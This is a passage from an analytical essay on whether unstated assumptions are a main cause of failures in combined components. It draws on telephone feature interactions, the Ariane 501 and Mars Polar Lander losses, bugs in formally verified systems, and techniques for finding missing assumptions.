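In Zave's example of features for a busy line, a priority rule lets voice mail prevent call forwarding from acting. The subscriber wanted voice mail to take priority and got it, so the answer to question 1 is no and the interaction is not a failure. The description of call forwarding still omits the assumption that no higher-priority feature is on, and this assumption is false. A false unstated assumption is therefore not enough to cause a failure.

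Engineers may even leave out such assumptions on purpose. Hay and Atlee propose a general way to combine features by priority in *Composing Features and Resolving Interactions* (2000). If several features are about to make incompatible changes, the system carries out only a compatible subset of the changes, favouring the features with the highest priority. They want to maintain "the illusion that features are separate concerns" because it lets different teams design features at the same time and simplifies each design. A designer who had to list every feature that might take priority would lose these benefits.

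The method depends on choosing the right priorities. Zave also describes a subscriber who forwards calls from certain people and has a Quiet Time feature, which asks callers whether their call is urgent and disconnects them if it is not. If Quiet Time acts first, it can turn away someone whose calls the subscriber had arranged to receive. The opposite priority would have satisfied the subscriber, so this is not a goal conflict. Forwarding relied on the assumption that no other feature would end the call first.

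### The best case for the strong version

The unlisted number example refutes the strong version of the claim, but a defender can still explain surprisingly many other cases. For example, a defender can usually restate competition for resources as an assumption of exclusive access, even though it looks like a separate cause.

In an example from Bredereke, a pizza chain advertises a single telephone number, and a feature called Area Number Calling connects each customer to the nearest branch. This feature has to query a database to find the branch, and call screening has to query one to fetch the list of numbers that a subscriber may not call. Some switches allow only one query per call, to protect against endless loops, so a subscriber with call screening on such a switch cannot order a pizza through the advertised number. A defender of the view that every interaction comes from an unstated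 assumption can say that each feature was designed on the assumption that no other feature would need the query.

The same restatement works for call waiting and three-way calling. Both need a piece of equipment called a bridge to handle a second call, and Au and Atlee explain that the switch allocates only one bridge to each line. The restatement also works for races, if exclusive access means access for a period of time. Each call-back feature, for instance, needs the other person's telephone to stay free from the time the feature checks it until the feature calls it.

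A more general argument follows from David Parnas's principle of information hiding, under which the interface between two modules is the set of assumptions they make about each other. As Bredereke explains, these include assumptions about behaviour as well as conventions for the form of messages. Suppose two modules both meet their specifications but fail together because one made a false assumption about the other. If the interface included that assumption, the other module should have made it true, so that module was not correct. Otherwise, the assumption was unstated. Correct modules can therefore fail together only because of an unstated assumption.

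This argument takes for granted that the assumptions in the interface are compatible. Suppose the documents for call screening and Area Number Calling each specify that the feature needs the only query. Both assumptions are now in writing, but the subscriber still cannot order a pizza. Neither feature violates its specification, and the fault lies with whoever combined them without comparing the documents. If W includes the one-query limit, and one query cannot serve both features, no system can satisfy both requirements and the case becomes a goal conflict. It stops being one if the telephone company allows a second query.

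### An explanation that fits every failure

The main objection to the thesis is that these restatements are so easy to make. If someone can always find a suitable assumption after components with compatible requirements fail, the thesis can't be used to predict which components will fail together.

Other explanations are just as flexible. The fan and the burglar alarm could be competing for a shared resource, since the fan needs the air in the room to move and the alarm needs the room to be still. Movement could also be a signal with two meanings, since it can indicate a burglar or a fan. With a little effort, the interaction can even be described as a conflict between the goals of comfort and security. None of these descriptions is absurd, so there is no reason to prefer the thesis just because it also fits this example.

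Researchers who study boundary conditions faced a similar problem. Requirements cannot all be met in a situation where one of them fails, so without a further restriction, "the requirements are not all met" would count as a boundary condition for almost any set of requirements. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) therefore includes a clause that excludes conditions equivalent to the negation of the requirements. The clause still allows "someone needs a book for more than d days", which a librarian can watch for.

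The thesis needs a similar rule to exclude any assumption that merely amounts to "the requirement will be met". The rule would exclude the weakest assumption, "if W and S hold, then R holds", but not "no fan is turning in the room", which an engineer might think of only after hearing about the fan.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that it is informative only where engineers could have named the assumption beforehand. One could then test an individual explanation by asking engineers to list the assumptions of one feature without knowing how the other works, and asking someone else to compare the list with a description of the other feature. If the comparison reveals the clash, the missing assumption explains why nobody had prevented the failure. If the engineers could have listed the assumption only after the failure, it just redescribes the failure.

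One of Zave's examples would probably pass this test. A conference server telephones Alice at her personal number, where a feature called Find Me plays a recorded message while it searches for her. The server treats the message as a person answering and prompts for an identification code. Nobody enters one, so the call ends before Alice can answer. The server's designers assumed that whoever answers a call is a person. They could easily have named this assumption, and answering machines had already made it false.

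Other assumptions would have been easy to write down, but doing so would not have helped at the time. Zave mentions a call-waiting feature that interrupts every channel of the first call when the user switches to the second. On a videophone, this interrupts the picture unnecessarily, but when every call carried only voice, nobody reading "calls carry only voice" would have had a reason to object. Bredereke recalls that everyone working on a new mobile network would once have agreed that it needed far more capacity for receiving data than for sending it. A few years later, many planned services needed equal capacity for both. Bredereke admits to not knowing how to prepare for changes that nobody anticipates.

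With this restriction, the thesis can be wrong about particular failures, whereas the weak version cannot. The restriction also determines which failures count toward the moderate version, that unstated assumptions are the most frequent preventable cause. Failures like the one with the conference server count, but the one with the unlisted number does not, and neither does the one with the videophone, at least from the original designers' point of view.

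The telephone benchmark cannot provide this count. Au and Atlee specified features separately and then used software to look for interactions between them. They counted 23 interactions in the benchmark, and their software detected 11. They expected four more, including Alice calling herself, once the software could check written assumptions. But the benchmark was already public when they wrote their specifications, so they could have known which assumptions would matter. Cameron and colleagues' examples also illustrate a broad range of problems and are not a random sample, so the share with a given cause does not show how common that cause is in practice.

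## What failures in built systems show

Records of systems that people built and ran are better evidence of how often unstated assumptions cause failures than the telephone benchmark is. Some come from accident inquiries, where investigators could read the engineers' documents, and others from studies that count the errors in one or more systems.

### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 30 seconds after lift-off it veered off course, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movements and sends the results to the main computer. The rocket carried an active unit and a backup, with identical hardware and software. The software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

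One function in this software aligned the unit before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement. If an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the function let the launch team restart the countdown without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They did so once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the function. The project kept it anyway, presumably because the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked.

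The function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Such an integer cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large, with these results:

1. The conversion caused an error, and the code had no protection against it.
2. The backup unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error.
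3. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data.
5. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

The assumption that failed was that horizontal bias would always fit into 16 bits while the function was running, as it had on Ariane 4. The engineers had analysed the software's conversions and found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four. The board heard that they left the other three unprotected because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Project partners at several contractual levels made this decision together.

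Several organisations had knowingly made the assumption, but an outsider could hardly have found it. The board found no justification for the decision in the source code, and concluded that the amount of documentation had hidden the assumption from external reviewers. The unit's specification listed no limits on its use, and the partners had agreed to leave out the Ariane 5 trajectory. A reviewer therefore had neither the largest value the software could handle nor the velocities it would meet. The board thinks that a declared limit would have revealed the mismatch.

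Ariane 501 is therefore a good example of an assumption that engineers could have written down beforehand and someone else could have checked. The assumption was unstated in the specification, but the partners knew about it.

The board did not consider the conversion error sufficient to destroy the rocket, and called the decision to shut down the processor the one that "finally proved fatal". Engineers on the Ariane programme designed their error handling for random hardware faults, where switching to a healthy backup makes sense. But a design error affects both units, because both run the same software. The shutdown rule depended on a second assumption, that errors come from broken hardware. The board attributed this assumption to the programme's culture, which suggests that few people there would have thought to write it down.

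A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would also have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. In 1992, the project decided to use simulated inertial units in its full-system tests, partly because it considered the real ones fully qualified. One of the board's 14 recommendations was to search the flight software for all implicit assumptions about the values that equipment supplies. Another was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, which would have saved this flight even if nobody had found the assumption.

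### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. To save money, the project had decided that the spacecraft would not transmit data during its descent, so the board had to work from designs, documents and tests. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) lists 33 possible failures, seven of which the board considered plausible. The board had little doubt that early shutdown of the descent engines was the most probable.

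The lander had three legs, which unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface. A sensor in each leg detected touchdown, and the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds or the lander might tip over. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. But the jolt of unfolding could also trigger a sensor. In tests, the false signal typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, which was often long enough for two readings.

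The software stored the false touchdown in a variable. At 40 metres, it checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The false signals had stopped long before, so every sensor passed. But the software never reset the variable, so it would have shut down the engines immediately. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the intended 2.4. The team working on the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the fault by adding one line of code.

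The software designers had assumed that two positive readings meant contact with the ground. Others on the project had evidence against this, because a test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Two weeks later, the software team reviewed the touchdown code line by line without considering those signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend.

Under the system requirements, the software was also not allowed to use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. This requirement was meant to protect against faulty sensors and false signals, but it did not mention either. When engineers turned the system requirements into a software specification, they included everything about touchdown except this requirement.

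The loss is therefore an imperfect example of an unstated assumption. The programmers assumed something false about the sensors, but they would have had less need to if their specification had included the missing sentence. One could equally call the cause a dropped requirement, and the remedy would then be to compare the two documents rather than search for assumptions.

The board also reported that the project had to land on Mars for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, the previous lander, which was already cheap. Many of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many key technical areas each depended on a single person. The board thought these conditions led to a breakdown in communication between groups. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error prevented the software from receiving the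 signals. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The touchdown sensors reacted to a jolt, as sensors of this type do, and the Ariane units shut down as their specification required. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls accidents like these component interaction accidents. They result from how components behave together, and every component may be working as specified. *System safety* (2018), a blog post about her work, quotes her as treating safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem". Her method for analysing accidents also covers component failures and the organisations that build and run a system.

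Her book *Engineering a Safer World* defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time under given conditions. If a driver brakes too late to avoid hitting the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Making the brakes more reliable would not prevent this accident. The book concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

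Some component interaction accidents involve no unstated assumption. Leveson's book describes an automated train whose doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. Both rules can be written down and still conflict when passengers need to leave a burning train in a tunnel. Component interaction accidents, as Leveson defines them, therefore include goal conflicts, so evidence that these accidents are common does not establish that unstated assumptions are a common cause.

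Ladkin also pointed out in 1999 that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how people divide the system into subsystems. In Ariane 5, the failure was a component failure if the whole inertial unit is one component whose job is to provide flight data throughout the launch. But if the alignment function and the error handling are separate components, each did what its designers intended, and it was an interaction failure.

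Leveson compared five spacecraft losses that involved software. In Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she concludes that in most cases the components operated according to their specifications. Her descriptions also make it possible to ask what premise failed in each case and where it was written:

| Loss | What went wrong | Where the relevant fact was written |
|---|---|---|
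| Ariane 501, 1996 | a value did not fit into 16 bits | the partners knew the risk, but the unit's specification omitted the limit |
| SOHO solar observatory, 1998 (contact lost for four months) | a changed procedure left a necessary software function switched off | in an email, but not in the procedure |
| Milstar satellite, 1999 | an engineer entered a wrong constant | no hidden premise needed |
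| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | thruster data were in English units instead of metric | accounts differ |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | unfolding the legs triggered the touchdown sensors | in test results, but not in the software specification |

In three of the five cases, someone had information that was not readily available to the people who relied on the component. A simple error in a data file put the Milstar satellite in a useless orbit, and nobody was clearly responsible for catching the error.

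The Mars Climate Orbiter is the hardest case to classify because Leveson reports three accounts of the failure. The official investigators recommended training the programmers to follow the interface specification, which implies that the requirement for metric units was written down. The journalist James Oberg claimed that JPL never specified the units. The developers said that the specification did require metric units, and that they had reused software from an earlier mission. The old thruster equation contained a conversion factor of 4.45 that was not clearly labelled, and the factor was lost when they replaced the equation with one for a different thruster. The cause was disregard of a written rule, an unstated assumption about units, or an undocumented detail in old code, depending on which account is right.

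Leveson also complains that several of the official reports blamed the software without investigating how the errors got there. Unstated assumptions are hard to count from accident reports because many reports do not record what the engineers had written down. She found other factors common to the losses, including complacency, unclear responsibility and unnecessary software functions. Counting an unstated assumption as the cause of an accident does not rule out these factors.

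### Reused parts and errors found in testing

Reuse separates a component from the people who know its assumptions. Leveson argues that reused software is probably less safe than new software, since its designers built it for a different system and environment. A record of safe use in the old system is then no evidence that the software will be safe in the new one, as Ariane 501 shows.

Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom call the clash of assumptions between reused parts "architectural mismatch". Their own project is limited evidence of how common it is, because they chose the parts, built the system and diagnosed the problems themselves. Nobody independently classified the faults, and no second team built the same system from parts with compatible assumptions.

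Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft is broader, because it did not begin with a failed mission. As Leveson summarises it, Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft most commonly came from two sources:

- differences between the documented requirements and what the system actually needed in order to work
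- misunderstandings about the software's interface with the rest of the system

The second source mostly involves assumptions. A programmer who misunderstands an interface holds a false belief about another component, although the correct information may well be in a document. The first source is more mixed, including both requirements that nobody thought of and requirements that would have been adequate if the environment had behaved as expected. Lutz's results therefore support the view that dangerous errors tend to occur where software meets its surroundings, but they don't measure how many assumptions were unstated.

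### Bugs around verified code

Engineers who write a computer-checked proof that a program is correct have to state every premise the proof uses, so one might expect unstated assumptions to cause fewer failures in such software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for the bugs that remain in three of these systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The proofs cover the protocols the servers use to coordinate. Unverified code, which the researchers call the shim layer, connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

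They read the code and documentation, tested the systems with faulty networks and disks, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They spent more than eight months on this and specifically searched for errors in the protocols. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | the server crashes if a client's request arrives in pieces |
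| Verification tools | 3 | the tools approve an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | a check tests the wrong variable |
| Verified protocols | 0 | none found |

Fonseca and colleagues attribute all 11 bugs in the shim layer to mismatches between the shim's behavior and the assumptions about it in the verified code. Five involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Verdi's programmers, for instance, assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. They also assumed that every entry in an on-disk log would be complete, but a server can crash while writing one.

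These assumptions were all false, but not all of them were unstated. Chapar's servers sent updates to one another using UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If the network duplicated an old update, the copy could overwrite a newer one. When Fonseca and colleagues reported this, Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee is valid if the explicit communication properties in their formal model hold. The assumption was therefore written down, but it was false of the network the servers used, so a valid proof had a false premise, as in the classroom version of the Warsaw landing.

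Another bug fits the definition of an unstated assumption exactly. When a Verdi server recovered after a long absence, another server had to list every entry it had missed. If there were more than 500,000, the function that made the list ran out of stack memory and the server crashed. The function came from verified code, but the proof did not account for stack memory, so it depended on there always being enough.

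The two specification bugs have different causes. The first is a missing requirement in IronFleet's specification. IronFleet's server was designed to carry out a request only once, even if it received the request twice over the network, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers already knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug. The other bug, the check of the wrong variable in a Chapar program, was a slip.

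The verification tools also had an interaction failure. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit theorem prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The build tool read the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and stopped reading before the second, which reported the crash. As a result, it approved every program, including one that asserted a plain falsehood. Whoever wrote the build tool evidently assumed that a report of no errors meant the prover had run.

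At least 12 of the 16 bugs (the 11 in the shim layer and the one in the build tool) thus involve a false assumption about another component. This is the best numerical evidence that assumptions explain these failures, but it does not establish that unstated assumptions are the most frequent preventable cause. The study classified bugs by where they were, not by whether anyone had written the assumption down. Its method also made this kind of bug more likely to be found, because Fonseca and colleagues worked partly by identifying each system's assumptions and looking for ways they could be wrong. They warn against generalising from three research prototypes and 16 bugs.

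Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. They also sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified systems, and 12 of those reports concerned protocols, with at least one for each system. They don't compare the totals because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Still, the contrast suggests that proofs remove errors from the part they cover, and that the remaining errors are mostly in the code and documents around it.

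The software testing company Antithesis describes a similar pattern in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Its *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in such programs even though Raft has a formal specification. The company argues that this code is only as reliable as the assumptions of its programmers, whether people or language models. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its argument concerns programs written from a specification, which is a weaker safeguard than a proof about the program itself.

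### Causes chosen in hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning how it turned out. It is a particular problem for an explanation that someone can fit to any failure afterwards. Once investigators know that a number was too large for 16 bits, the assumption that it would fit seems obvious, but before the flight it was one of a great many assumptions that had to be true.

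Investigators also have to decide where to stop tracing causes. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the choice of a "root cause" as arbitrary, because one can always add earlier events. Investigators may stop at a familiar type of event, the first event somebody could correct, a politically acceptable one, or the point where the information runs out. An unstated assumption is an attractive place to stop because recommending that people write it down next time takes little effort and embarrasses few people.

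The book's example is the American shootdown of a US Army helicopter over Iraq in 1994. The official report noted that the helicopter pilots had not changed to the radio frequency required in the no-fly zone, which makes them seem partly responsible. An independent account added that the pilots were following orders, because the American commander had exempted helicopters from the rule to deal with another safety problem. Someone who classified accidents from the official report alone would record a broken rule and miss the exception, which the written procedure apparently did not reflect. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, calls for a less subjective understanding of why accidents occur.

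Documents from before an accident are the best protection against hindsight, and both space inquiries found some. The Ariane engineers had put horizontal bias on their list of seven risky variables. Before the Mars Polar Lander arrived, more than 50 senior experts had drawn up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the landing could fail, which included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were satisfied. People in both projects had named the danger in advance, so the explanation is not merely a product of hindsight in these cases. But they wrongly concluded that they had dealt with the danger, and naming an assumption does little good if nobody checks it against the actual code or flight data.

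A long list of dangers will often include the one that later causes an accident, so it matters how many of the others never caused one. The Ariane engineers left three variables unprotected for similar reasons, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board reported a problem with only one. The board also remarked that reviews in a programme of this size successfully deal with "literally thousands" of problems and potential failures. It did not say how many of these were unstated assumptions, or how many more such assumptions remained in rockets that flew safely.

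None of the studies described here sampled combinations of components that worked. Without such a sample, finding an unstated assumption behind every failure would prove little, because successful systems have them too. Ariane 4, for example, flew with the same unprotected variable. A fairer test would give engineers both failed and successful combinations without revealing the outcomes, then ask them to list the assumptions missing from each specification and judge which were likely to be false. If they judged many more assumptions likely to be false in the combinations that failed, the explanation would have predictive value.

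Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) started from systems in use instead of from failures, surveying deployed, verified software in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*. They wanted to know how much verification benefits practical software development, but the systems they collected could provide some of the successful cases that such a test needs.

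## How missing assumptions can be found

Accident investigators know what went wrong, so they can work back to the false assumption. Engineers looking for that assumption before an accident have only their own descriptions to work from. Whether they can find it depends largely on whether those descriptions already include a term for what the assumption is about.

### Gaps that a program can find

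In the SCR method (short for Software Cost Reduction), engineers write requirements as tables, which a program can search for gaps. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, use the example of a safety system for a nuclear reactor. It adds coolant when the water pressure is too low, unless the operator has overridden it:

| Water pressure | Coolant on | Coolant off |
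|---|---|---|
| High or permitted | never | always |
| Too low | if not overridden | if overridden |

The conditions in each row must not overlap, or the table could require two incompatible things at once. They must also cover every possibility, or the table would leave the system's behavior undefined in some situations.

The program checked 36 such tables from the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy aircraft. It reported 19 errors, of which 17 were genuine, and all 17 were missing cases. Three of them arose because a revised document divided steering into four phases instead of three, but some of the tables had not been updated. Two teams had carefully reviewed the document before it was published. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that a reader can see an overlap in the table itself, but must know every value a variable can take to notice a missing case. The document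 gave those values elsewhere or not at all.

SCR's tables of events are harder to check. They list only the events that change a variable, which otherwise keeps its value. The program does not check these tables for missing cases, and it could not distinguish an event that should change nothing from one that the engineers forgot.

A specification can cover every case and still be insufficient for its purpose. Sufficiency is Zave and Jackson's condition that R follows from S and W. DeVries (2017), in *Using Formal Analysis and Search-based Techniques*, checks a similar condition for requirements that engineers have divided into smaller ones. The division is complete if

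R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, W ⊢ R

A program called Ares searches for a situation in which all the smaller requirements are satisfied but R is not. In a model of an adaptive cruise control system, it found two incomplete requirements, the second after DeVries had corrected the first. Ares is guaranteed to find a counterexample if the model contains one. But an engineer writes the model's domain assumptions by hand, so the guarantee does not cover anything the engineer left out.

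No program can check whether the descriptions name everything in the world that matters. It would need a list of those things to compare them against, which the engineers don't have. If the reactor's coolant tank can run dry and no variable represents its level, the reactor can end up without coolant even though the table above covers every case.

### Working back from a failed goal

Engineers can extend their list by imagining failures. van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, start from the observation that goals and assumptions are often too ideal, so that some of them will fail from time to time. They call a condition that makes a goal fail an obstacle. In the notation used so far, O is an obstacle to the goal G if

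O, W ⊢ ¬G

and O is consistent with W, since an impossible condition is no threat.

To find obstacles, an analyst assumes that the goal has failed and works backwards through the descriptions. The burglar alarm shows how this goes. Its goal is that the system calls the police only if there is a burglar:

1. Negate the goal: the system calls the police and there is no burglar.
2. The system calls whenever the sensor detects movement, so replace the call with its cause: the sensor detects movement and there is no burglar.
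3. The sensor detects movement whenever something moves: something is moving and there is no burglar.
4. A turning fan moves: the fan is turning and there is no burglar.

The last line is an obstacle that an engineer can address. The analyst has to leave "only burglars move in the room" out of W, because step 3 would otherwise contradict it and end the search.

The same backward reasoning produced the boundary condition for the library, where a borrower's wishes conflicted with the staff's. That derivation needed both parties' requirements, but obstacle analysis needs only one goal, so the alarm's designers can start it without knowing about the temperature control.

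The designers may not get as far as step 4, which requires someone to have written down that a fan moves. Without this fact, the derivation stops at "something is moving and there is no burglar". But they can then ask what else moves in an empty living room, which soon brings to mind cats, curtains and probably fans. This is a much better question than "What have we forgotten?", which brings to mind very little. The method therefore reduces the foresight that engineers need but doesn't eliminate it.

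The analyst then estimates how likely and how serious each obstacle is, and adds requirements to deal with the worst. For example, the alarm could ignore movement while the fan is on. A new requirement can have obstacles of its own (a burglar might come in while the fan is on), so the analysis has no natural end, and someone has to decide when the remaining risk is acceptable.

*Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, describes missing requirements as a major source of software failure and says they often result from poor anticipation of what could go wrong. This is close to the thesis about unstated assumptions, but a missing requirement is a different mistake from a missing assumption, even if poor anticipation causes both.

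### Computing which environments are safe

If a component is simple enough to describe as a finite set of states, a program can compute everything the component needs from its environment. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) presents a way to do this with model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a system. A model checker normally lets a component's environment do anything, so it reports many failures that would never happen in practice. The paper's version determines whether the component satisfies a required property in every environment, in none, or in exactly those that meet a certain assumption. In the last case, it also works out the assumption.

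The university's enrolment procedure makes a small example. The procedure reads the number of students in a course and then writes a number that is one higher. Biology exceeded its limit because another enrolment changed the number between the read and the write. The property is that no such outside change occurs at that time. The procedure has two states, idle and busy:

| State | Read | Write | Outside change |
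|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | becomes busy | cannot happen | stays idle |
| Busy | cannot happen | becomes idle | error |

Suppose first that the rest of the system can observe the reads and writes. The computation has three steps:

1. Combine the component with the property, which gives the table above, and hide any actions that the environment cannot observe. Here there are none.
2. Treat a state as an error if the component can get from it to the error by hidden actions alone, since no environment could prevent that. Neither state qualifies.
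3. If the same visible history can lead to several states, merge them, and treat the result as an error if any of them is one. Then delete the error and every action that leads to it.

Only the entry for an outside change in the busy state disappears. The remaining entries form the assumption, which allows outside changes only while the procedure is idle. (The program places no restrictions on actions that cannot happen.) This is the familiar premise that nothing else changes, limited to the exact period when the procedure needs it to hold.

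Now suppose that the reads and writes are hidden. Nobody can see when the procedure switches between idle and busy, so an outside change to the number might be harmless or might cause an error. Step 3 treats it as an error in either case. The code is the same as before, but the assumption is now much stronger. It is that nobody else ever changes the number, which makes the procedure useless in a university with two registrars.

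Programmers usually solve this problem with a lock, which only one component can hold at a time. In Giannakopoulou and colleagues' main example, a component called the writer takes a lock before it changes a shared variable. The program computes that the environment must take the lock too. If the environment uses the variable without the lock, it can't stop the writer from taking the lock and using the variable at the same time. Step 2 therefore counts the environment's unlocked access as the error.

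They prove that the result is the weakest assumption. For every environment E, component T and property P, with A as the computed assumption:

E satisfies A if and only if E and T together satisfy P

The assumption thus rules out exactly the unsafe environments. It is a rule about visible events, unlike the formula "if W and S hold, then R holds", so someone who knows nothing about the component's code can check another component against it.

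Giannakopoulou and colleagues tried the method on the plan-execution software of K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. A developer suspected that the code might violate a property of a variable shared by two components, but could not find a run in which it did. One component, combined with its locks and the property, had 524 states, and the assumption computed from it had seven. The assumption required the other component to take a lock before reading the variable and to hold the lock until it had cleared the variable. The other component's design met this condition.

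The method has limits even for small components. It handles only safety properties (something bad never happens), not liveness properties (something good eventually happens), so it would miss the two call-back features that keep trying and never connect. Step 3 can take exponential time in the worst case, although it caused no difficulty for the rover. The method can also compute an absurd assumption, for example that the environment holds a lock forever. Giannakopoulou and colleagues regard such a result as a sign that something is wrong with the component.

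Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu later used a learning algorithm to approximate the same result. The algorithm builds a candidate assumption by checking whether particular sequences of events are safe for the component. A model checker then tests whether the component works under the candidate and whether the rest of the system satisfies it. If either test fails, the checker produces a sequence of events that shows why. This sequence either reveals a real violation or helps improve the candidate.

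Learning can stop as soon as it finds an assumption that is good enough for the current system, which can save a lot of work. But this assumption may be stricter than necessary, and could then exclude a harmless component that someone wants to add later.

### How far an environment may deviate

Kang (2023), in *Reasoning about the Robustness of Protocols*, asks two questions about assumptions: how do engineers know which ones they are making, and what happens if those turn out to be wrong? Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, answer the second question by comparing the weakest assumption A with the environment E that the designers expected. They define the robustness of a system as

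Δ = beh(A) − beh(E)

where beh(X) is the set of event sequences that X allows. Robustness is thus everything unexpected that the environment could do without violating the property. If an unstated assumption fails and the resulting events are all in Δ, the omission does no harm to that property.

Their main example resembles the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients fatal overdoses. The operator selects X-rays or an electron beam, confirms the choice and fires. The X-ray mode uses about 100 times as much current, so a spreader has to be in place to weaken the beam. The designers expect the operator to choose correctly the first time. But an operator who selects X-rays by mistake can go back, select the electron beam, confirm and fire before the machine has finished switching. The patient then receives the X-ray beam without the spreader.

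A redesigned machine cannot fire until it has finished switching. The program found three kinds of operator behaviour that are safe with the new design but unsafe with the old, including trying to fire before switching has finished. It found none that are safe only with the old design, so the new one is strictly more robust.

In a second study, Zhang and colleagues compared two protocols for sending messages over a network. The simple protocol was designed for a perfect network, while the Alternating Bit Protocol repeats each message until the right acknowledgement arrives. The program grouped the harmless deviations into 4 classes for the simple protocol and 107 for the Alternating Bit Protocol. The ratio means little, because losing a message marked 0 and losing one marked 1 count as different classes. Lost, duplicated or corrupted messages accounted for 99 of the 107 classes. The other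 eight involved acknowledgements that the receiver had never sent. Nobody had known the protocol could tolerate these.

The researchers had expected the simple protocol to tolerate nothing, but it tolerated corruption of the bit that marks each message. It did so only because the property they had written did not mention that bit. A high robustness score can therefore result from a weak requirement.

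Two later papers develop the idea. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) gives a new formal definition of robustness, in which Δ defines a safe operating envelope. *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs* describes a technique for changing a design so that it tolerates deviations.

### Specifications that mention only their own feature

The computed assumptions each come from a single component. Another approach combines the features and checks whether each still meets its own specification. This is useful only if checking against a specification can reveal an interaction with a feature its author did not know about.

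In *Feature-interaction detection based on feature-based specifications* (2013), Apel, von Rhein and colleagues investigated how often that happens. They give the example of a building with fire control, which turns on sprinklers, and flood control, which shuts off the water when it detects water on the floor. In a fire, the sprinklers wet the floor, flood control shuts off the water and the building burns down. A rule that fire control takes priority would expose the conflict, but only someone who knew about both features could write it.

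A specification is called feature-based if it refers only to its own feature and to those on which that feature's code already depends. In an email program with optional encryption and forwarding, for example, the encryption feature requires that a message that arrives encrypted also be encrypted when it goes out again. This rule mentions incoming and outgoing mail, which belong to the basic program, but not forwarding. Suppose Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, and Bob's program forwards it to Dan. If Bob doesn't have Dan's key, the message goes out as plain text. A model checker that tries every combination of circumstances will find this case and report the violation.

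Apel and colleagues examined 10 existing systems with between four and nine features each. Of the systems' 56 specifications, 49 (88%) were feature-based, and these detected 24 of the 32 known interactions (75%). Detection ranged from all eight interactions in an elevator system to one of four in a file system. Four of the systems had no known interactions.

These figures give some reason to think that engineers can prepare for unknown features. An engineer can write the encryption rule without thinking of forwarding, because the rule covers all outgoing mail. However, earlier researchers had already found the 32 interactions by automatically checking the same systems. Those checks would have missed interactions that violated no written specification, so the true detection rate could be much lower. The method also needs the code of both features, so a developer cannot use it to check a feature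 against one that does not exist yet.

Every specification that was not feature-based concerned two interacting features. One required the program to be able to read a message before verifying its signature, but the function that tests whether a message is readable belonged to the encryption feature. Moving this function into the basic program would have made the specification feature-based. Apel and colleagues call that a hack, because it would only disguise the dependency.

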